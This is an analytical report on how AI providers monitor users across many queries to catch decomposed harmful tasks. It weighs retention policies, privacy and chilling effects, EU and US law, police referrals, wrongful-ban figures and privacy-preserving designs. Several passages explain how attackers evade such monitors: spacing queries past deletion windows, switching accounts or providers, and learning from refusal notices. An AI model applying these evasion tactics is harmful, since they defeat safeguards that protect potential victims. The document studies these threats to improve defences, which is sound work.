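Identity checks don't work when someone downloads a model and runs it on their own computer, because the provider never receives the queries and so can't link them. Brown and colleagues estimate that open models have historically lagged closed ones by six months or more. In September 2026, the best open model scored about 46 on Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index, according to its developer, Xiaomi, while Claude Opus 5.5 scored 58.

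An attacker with a model as good as the provider's might still send the provider some requests. Brown and colleagues give the example of someone whose own computer produces one token (roughly a word or part of a word) per second, while the provider's hardware runs the same model a hundred times faster. That speed could determine whether a task with many rounds of planning and correction succeeds. The provider may also offer search tools or private data that the attacker cannot copy. A monitor could catch requests sent to the provider, but not the ones the attacker runs slowly at home.

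## Privacy, wrongful flags and reporting to the police

To detect a harmful task spread over several queries, a user-level monitor needs the user's past queries, or at least scores or summaries made from them, each stored with a stable identifier. The provider has to keep these records for as long as an attack might last. If an attacker asks one question a week, a 12-part task takes 11 weeks, and a provider that deletes everything after 30 days never has more than five of the questions at once.

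### How long providers keep conversations

According to Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?*, the company erases a chat from its systems within 30 days of the user deleting it, but it can keep a flagged chat for two years and the classifier's scores for seven. ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' terms, quotes a similar 30-day rule from OpenAI's privacy policy, with exceptions for fraud, abuse and security.

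Google's retention periods vary by product. Google's *Abuse monitoring* gives 55 days for the Gemini API, which software developers use. For the consumer app, Google's *Gemini* describes automatic deletion after 18 months unless the user chooses otherwise. Under an older policy, Google (2025) kept chats for up to three years if human reviewers had read them. Google has separate rules for its cloud customers.

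| Service | Ordinary conversations | Flagged or reviewed conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Claude, consumer plans | Until the user deletes them, then up to 30 days | Text up to 2 years, scores up to 7 years |
| ChatGPT | Up to 30 days after deletion | Longer for abuse, security or legal reasons |
| OpenAI API | Up to 30 days | Longer if needed to prevent harm |
| Gemini app | 18 months by default | Up to 3 years if a person reviewed them (2025 policy) |
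| Gemini API | 55 days | 55 days |
| Google Cloud, most Google models | No routine abuse log | Up to 90 days |

The longer retention periods are of limited help against decomposition because they apply mainly to conversations that already looked suspicious, and a decomposed task consists of requests that don't. A provider could therefore keep a novelist's flagged murder scene for two years but delete an attacker's innocent-looking requests after a month. Google's three-year copies don't help in judging an account either, because Google stored them separately from the user's account.

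Consumer chats are an exception, since many people never delete theirs. But attackers can delete their own chats, so the longest histories will tend to belong to people with no reason to worry about being watched.

A court can also order a company to keep data it promised to delete. In 2025, OpenAI objected to a court order that required it to keep deleted ChatGPT conversations it would normally have erased within 30 days. It attributed the order to demands by The New York Times. Business customers with zero data retention weren't affected, because OpenAI didn't store their data.

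### The privacy objection

People tell chatbots things they might not tell anyone else. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users, more than a million people, had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Many others ask about an illness, a debt or a crime they are afraid they have committed.

Combining such questions reveals more than the person chose to disclose in any one of them. The legal scholar Daniel Solove called this problem "aggregation" in *A Taxonomy of Privacy* (2006). It affects people who have done nothing wrong. A woman planning to leave a violent husband might ask how to find a tracking device in a car, open a bank account he can't see and buy a phone that isn't in her name. Together, her questions resemble those of someone preparing to commit a crime and disappear. A provider that connects them might flag her, and its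 record of her plans would endanger her if her husband saw it.

Neil Richards, another legal scholar, argued in *The Dangers of Surveillance* (2013) that being watched also discourages people from reading and thinking freely, and gives the watcher power over them. On this view, monitoring does harm even if the provider never bans anyone by mistake. A count of wrongful flags would leave out people who decided not to ask a question.

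There is evidence that people avoid subjects when they think someone is watching, mostly from the period after June 2013, when newspapers revealed the extent of the US government's internet surveillance. Jonathon Penney's *Chilling Effects* (2016) examined visits to 48 Wikipedia articles related to terrorism and found that they fell by at least a fifth after the revelations. Alex Marthews and Catherine Tucker's *Government Surveillance and Internet Search Behavior* compared 282 Google search terms across 11 countries and found that people searched less for terms that independent raters thought might get someone into trouble with the US government.

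Surveys suggest that fewer people deliberately change their behavior. The Pew Research Center asked 475 American adults about the same revelations in *Americans' Privacy Strategies Post-Snowden* (2015). Among those who had heard of the surveillance, 13% said they had avoided certain terms online.

These studies concern government surveillance that dominated the news, not a company's monitoring policy that few of its users have read. The Wikipedia and Google figures also don't show whether the people who stayed away had good reasons to look something up or were only curious. The effect could be smaller for chatbots because the monitoring gets less attention, or larger because the conversations are more personal. Based on this evidence, some harmless people would probably ask less if they knew a provider was judging their whole history, but the studies don't show how many.

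### The providers' case

The companies argue that they can't find some attacks without keeping data. Axios quotes Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy, describing someone who asks about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation and about remote access, or what security tools can detect, in another. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* (2026) gives the example of attackers who send hundreds of slight variations of a prompt, hoping that one will work.

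Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* adds that monitoring can protect the customer. If someone steals a company's login details, the provider may notice only because the account's activity changes. OpenAI also argues that context helps distinguish legitimate work from misuse. A request for attack code might look less worrying if the same user has spent months testing their own company's systems. More context could clear some people whom a monitor that checks each prompt separately would flag.

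Anthropic acted on these arguments at the risk of losing business. It called its 30-day retention rule for its most capable models "essential", although it expected the rule to be unpopular. By default, no employee can read the retained data. When an automated system flags something, only a small set of approved reviewers may look, and a log they cannot alter records each time they do.

Customers still objected. CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* reported that the policy had led companies such as Microsoft to restrict internal use of the models, and that Anthropic reversed it within three months. Anthropic gave eligible customers zero retention while it built an alternative. It may have judged that large banks and similar customers posed little risk, but the reversal shows that it could do without some of the data it had called essential.

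The providers' argument shows that a monitor needs some memory, but it doesn't show how much, or that people have to be able to read what it stores. The companies have offered their more private alternatives only to businesses. OpenAI's zero-retention controls don't apply to ordinary ChatGPT plans, where people are most likely to discuss their marriages and health.

### European rules on profiling and bans

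The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, defines profiling as automated processing that evaluates aspects of a person, such as their behaviour or reliability. User-level detection fits that definition. The law still applies if the provider replaces names with hashes but can connect those hashes to people. The provider needs a legal basis for the processing, such as a legitimate interest in preventing misuse that outweighs the user's interests. It must also collect no more data than it needs and keep it no longer than necessary, so it can't collect or keep data just because it might be useful later.

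Article 22 gives people a right not to face a decision made solely by automated means if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions authorised by law come with safeguards. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can ask for a human to intervene and can contest the decision.

A warning probably doesn't affect someone significantly enough for Article 22 to apply. Losing an account needed for work might, and a report to the police is more likely to. Adding a human reviewer doesn't necessarily take a decision outside Article 22. In its 2023 judgment on SCHUFA, a German credit-scoring company, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a score can count as an automated decision if another company relies heavily on it. By the same reasoning, a provider whose reviewers approve nearly every ban a classifier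 suggests could struggle to argue that people make the decisions.

The Digital Services Act (DSA) has more specific rules for hosting services, which store information that users provide:

- When a hosting service suspends or closes an account for illegal content or a breach of its terms, it must give the user a clear statement of reasons.
- If it learns of information that raises a suspicion of a crime threatening someone's life or safety, it must promptly tell the police or courts.
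- An online platform, meaning a hosting service that also spreads users' content to the public, must accept complaints for at least six months. It can't decide them by automated means alone. Small companies are generally exempt.

It is unclear how far these duties apply to private conversations with a chatbot. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) treats only some aspects of Claude.ai as covered. If private chats fall outside the law, a European who loses an account because of a private chat would have to rely on the GDPR and the company's own appeals process.

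The DSA also requires companies to publish indicators of the accuracy and possible error rate of their automated moderation. These figures would help in judging user-level detection, but companies have to publish them only for services the law covers.

### When a company may tell the police

In the United States, the Stored Communications Act generally bars communications providers from giving the government the contents of customers' messages without a warrant or other legal process. The Act allows but doesn't oblige a provider to disclose them if it believes in good faith that an emergency involving danger of death or serious physical injury requires disclosure without delay. Congress does require providers to report apparent child sexual abuse material to a national clearing house. Anthropic made 15,079 such reports in the first half of 2026 (Anthropic, 2026). In most of those cases, it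 could match an image with a database of known material, but no database can show whether someone means to carry out a threat.

Canada's federal privacy law for companies, PIPEDA, also lets a company disclose personal information without consent in an emergency that threatens someone's life, health or security. The company must then promptly inform the person the information is about in writing, if they are alive. It can also give the authorities personal information on its own initiative if it has reasonable grounds to believe that the information relates to a crime that someone has committed or is about to commit.

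Laws like these leave much of the decision to the company, which is why OpenAI's own threshold mattered so much in the Tumbler Ridge case. In April 2026, OpenAI described its process as follows:

1. Automated systems, including classifiers and lists of known harmful material, flag an account or a conversation.
2. Trained reviewers read the flagged activity in context. They can dismiss it, ban the user or send the case for more detailed review.
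3. If there are signs of serious harm in the real world, investigators assess the risk using structured criteria. Mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases.
4. OpenAI tells the police if it finds an imminent and credible risk to others.

The looser criteria OpenAI adopted should reduce the number of dangerous people it fails to report, but they will probably also lead it to report more people who were writing fiction or expressing anger. OpenAI's description doesn't give the number of referrals or how many were mistaken, so nobody can tell from it whether the balance is right.

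Anthropic publishes more about the requests it receives than about the referrals it makes to the police. Its policy allows disclosure in response to an emergency request if the company believes this is necessary to prevent death or serious physical injury. In the second half of 2025, it received no emergency requests. It received two legal demands for the contents of eight accounts and complied with both. It also received 20 demands for information such as names and email addresses, and provided data in seven cases. These figures cover government requests and exclude cases in which Anthropic approached the police itself.

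The two companies' standards use similar words but apply to different situations. A police officer who makes an emergency request already has a reason to suspect someone, but a provider that refers a user to the police may be the only one with such a reason. A mistaken referral could send armed officers to the home of someone who had shared a violent fantasy with a chatbot.

### How many bans are mistakes

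The best public figures on wrongful bans come from Anthropic, which banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026. Users appealed 398,000 times, and the company reversed 42,000 bans. Three earlier reports, which Anthropic published in February 2025, August 2025 and January 2026, allow a comparison:

| Period | Bans | Appeals | Reversals | Reversals per 100 appeals | Reversals per 100 bans |
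|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4.2 | 0.14 |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 2.9 | 0.14 |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.3 | 0.12 |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 10.6 | 0.37 |

Bans rose almost eightfold between the last two periods, while reversals rose about 25-fold. Anthropic may have banned people less carefully, become more generous with appeals, or banned more people for reasons that are easy to get wrong. The 2026 total includes bans for misuse, breaking the terms of service and using Claude from an unsupported region, and there is no way to separate out the bans that resulted from user-level detection.

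The 0.37% figure is an unreliable estimate of the share of bans that were mistakes. Many innocent people won't appeal, because they don't know how, don't expect a fair hearing or can use another company's model. Some successful appeals will have come from attackers who lied convincingly. A reversal may also fall in a later period than the ban it corrects.

By a rough calculation, 0.37% of bans were wrong if the 42,000 reversals were the only mistakes. If instead the people who appealed were typical of everyone banned, and Anthropic judged every appeal correctly, 10.6% of bans were wrong, or about 1.2 million. The second estimate is too high if wrongly banned people are much more likely to appeal than attackers. But it may be too low if Anthropic rejects many valid appeals, so the true number could lie outside this range.

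The false positive rate is the share of all harmless users who are wrongly flagged, so even an exact count of mistaken bans isn't enough to calculate it. If Claude had a hypothetical 100 million harmless users, 42,000 wrongful bans would be 0.04% and 1.2 million would be 1.2%. One person can have several accounts, so the number of banned accounts may differ from the number of banned people. The figures also leave out people whom a monitor flagged but the company didn't ban, since they had no ban to appeal.

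A provider could measure its error rate much better by asking independent reviewers to judge a random sample of flags, including those that didn't lead to a ban. To estimate the number of missed attackers, it would also need a sample of accounts it hadn't flagged. Attackers are so rare that this sample would have to be very large, and reviewing it would mean reading the conversations of many people nobody suspected.

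### Responses short of a ban

How much a wrongful flag harms the user depends on how the provider responds. A milder response lets the provider act on weaker evidence, and therefore earlier, but leaves an attacker with more options.

| Response | Cost to a harmless user | What an attacker can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | Embarrassment, perhaps fewer questions in future | Continue, knowing that the provider has noticed |
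| Holding an answer for a further check | A delay | Continue if the check finds nothing |
| Refusing certain subjects | Lost answers on those subjects | Ask about anything else |
| Identity check | Giving up a document or a photograph | Continue with borrowed or forged papers |
| Temporary suspension | Days without the service | Wait, or use another account |
| Permanent ban | Loss of the account and its history | Use another account or provider |
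| Report to the police | Possible investigation | Depends on what the police do |

Google's *Abuse monitoring* describes several of these steps for developers. Google may first email a customer to ask about the suspicious use, then limit or suspend access. It reserves permanent closure for serious violations, but the closure can extend to other Google services, so a customer flagged by mistake could lose access to those too. Customers who face suspension or closure receive a link to appeal.

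Several checks in a row can make the harshest responses more accurate. In the earlier example of a million users, a detector flagged 90 attackers and 9,999 harmless people. Suppose that a larger model then reads each flagged history and keeps 90% of the attackers but only 5% of the harmless users, and that human reviewers do equally well on the remaining accounts:

| Stage | Attackers remaining | Harmless users remaining | Precision |
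|---|---|---|---|
| First flag | 90 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| After the larger model | 81 | about 500 | 14% |
| After human review | about 73 | about 25 | 74% |

A provider that banned people only after the last stage would wrongly ban about 25 people instead of 9,999. It would also miss 17 of the attackers it had first flagged, and human reviewers would have read the conversations of about 500 harmless people. Real checks would probably do worse, because the calculation assumes that the stages make mistakes independently, but a history that misleads the first model may also mislead the second model and the reviewer. If the provider doesn't hold back answers while it checks, an attacker may finish the harmful task before the last stage.

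Extra checks can also cause harm. The Next Web's *Anthropic's new privacy policy collects biometric data from flagged Claude users* describes a security incident involving Persona, the company that handles Anthropic's identity checks, in which about 2,500 files were accessible. It was unclear how sensitive the files were, but a person whose face data leaks can't replace their face as they would a password.

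Users also need to be told when a provider rejects their request or gives them a worse answer. Someone who silently receives a worse answer can't appeal, and may rely on it without knowing that a better one was available. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users*, reported that Anthropic had agreed to tell people when it rejected or downgraded a request over national security concerns. However, an attacker can learn from the same notice which requests the monitor has recognised, and such feedback made attacks far more successful in the simulations by Sun and colleagues. A provider could reduce the problem by telling users that it has restricted a subject, but not which earlier queries led to the decision.

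### Keeping less, or letting fewer people read it

The simplest way to reduce the private information in a monitor is to store scores instead of text. Wald's sequential test needs only a running total for each user, so the provider could add the evidence from each new query to the total and then delete the query. Anthropic already keeps its classifiers' scores longer than it keeps the conversations.

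If the provider keeps only a separate score for each question, it can't tell what the questions mean in combination or recalculate old scores when it finds a mistake in its classifier. A user who appeals would have only a score to dispute, and the reviewer would have no conversation to check it against. Short summaries would keep more of the meaning, but also more of what the user confided.

Google uses a different kind of reduced record for some advanced models. It processes logs into what it calls "anonymized shingles" to analyse patterns of use. In computing, shingles are short, overlapping sequences of words or characters that programs compare to find nearly identical texts. They should work well for detecting someone who submits hundreds of versions of one prompt, but much less well for detecting a decomposed task, whose parts may have few words in common.

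#### Storage that the customer controls

OpenAI's Private Safety Processing and Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards keep the text but limit who can read it. Under both systems, a business can store the records in its own cloud account while the provider's software looks for patterns across them. This protects privacy by keeping the text from the provider's employees, although the software still has to read it.

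The systems differ in who receives a flag. OpenAI receives only the type and severity of the activity, so it must decide whether to enforce its rules without being able to read the evidence. The customer receives the full alert. If OpenAI acts wrongly, the customer can choose to share relevant information in an appeal, but that may be the material it wanted to keep private.

Anthropic instead sends flags to the customer, whose own staff investigate them. A bank's security team can quickly recognise an authorised test that would puzzle an outsider, and already has permission to see the bank's confidential data. This arrangement works well if the attacker is a rogue employee or a thief with a stolen key, but it would work badly if the customer were a front for the attackers, who would then receive the warnings about themselves. Anthropic's choice of eligible customers is therefore an important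 part of the safeguard.

#### Looking at groups of conversations

Anthropic's Clio system describes groups of chats instead of judging individual users. A model first writes a short description of each chat, such as what the user wanted, and leaves out names and other identifying details. The system then groups similar descriptions and has a model summarise each group. It removes groups with too few conversations or users, and another model checks the remaining summaries for private information. According to *Clio*, analysts can then learn how people use Claude without reading millions of conversations.

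The minimum group size protects privacy but makes individual attackers harder to detect. *CLIOPATRA* (2026) gives the example of Clio removing groups of fewer than 50 chats. That would remove one person's 12 unusual questions, and for the same reason it would protect the woman planning to leave her husband. Clio is better suited to finding a new kind of misuse that many accounts share, which investigators can then look for by other means.

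Even these summaries can reveal private information. The final check relies on a language model that grades each summary's privacy from 1 to 5, and *CLIOPATRA* is about ways to extract private information from the output of systems like Clio. Removing names may not be enough to hide a person's identity if their situation is unusual.

#### One account per person without a name

Cryptographers have designed anonymous credentials that could let a provider link one person's accounts without learning who the person is. Adler, Hitzig, Jain and colleagues proposed using such credentials to distinguish real people from AI systems online in *Personhood Credentials* (2024). One version would work like this:

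1. A person proves their identity to an issuer, such as a government office, which gives each person only one credential.
2. The person's phone generates a secret number, and the issuer signs it without seeing it.
3. When the person opens an account, the phone proves to the AI provider that the issuer has signed its secret. The proof, known as a zero-knowledge proof, reveals neither the secret nor the signature.
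4. The phone also sends a tag that it calculates from the secret and the provider's name.

The last step can be written as:

tag = F( secret, provider's name )

F is a function that always gives the same output for the same inputs but is practically impossible to reverse. If someone tries to open a second account with OpenAI, the phone produces the same tag, and OpenAI can refuse the account or add it to the first account's history. The person's tag at Anthropic would be different, and the companies couldn't tell from the two tags that both belonged to one person.

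This would address the main weakness of user-level detection by making free, unlinkable accounts much harder to get. It would not stop people from selling or lending their credentials, and a corrupt issuer could create extra ones. Two providers still couldn't combine the parts of a task that an attacker had divided between them. If a provider found someone planning a murder, it could give the police the conversation but might not have the person's name.

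The credential would also make mistakes harder to escape. Today, someone wrongly banned can usually open another account, just as an attacker can. With a permanent tag, a mistaken ban could last for life. The provider could include the year in the calculation, so that everyone received a new tag each January:

tag = F( secret, provider's name, year )

A wrongly banned person would then have to wait at most a year to return, and so would an attacker. The provider also couldn't use the tag to connect this year's queries with last year's. Changing the tag less often, like keeping conversations longer, gives the monitor more evidence against a patient attacker but also gives the provider a longer record of everyone else.
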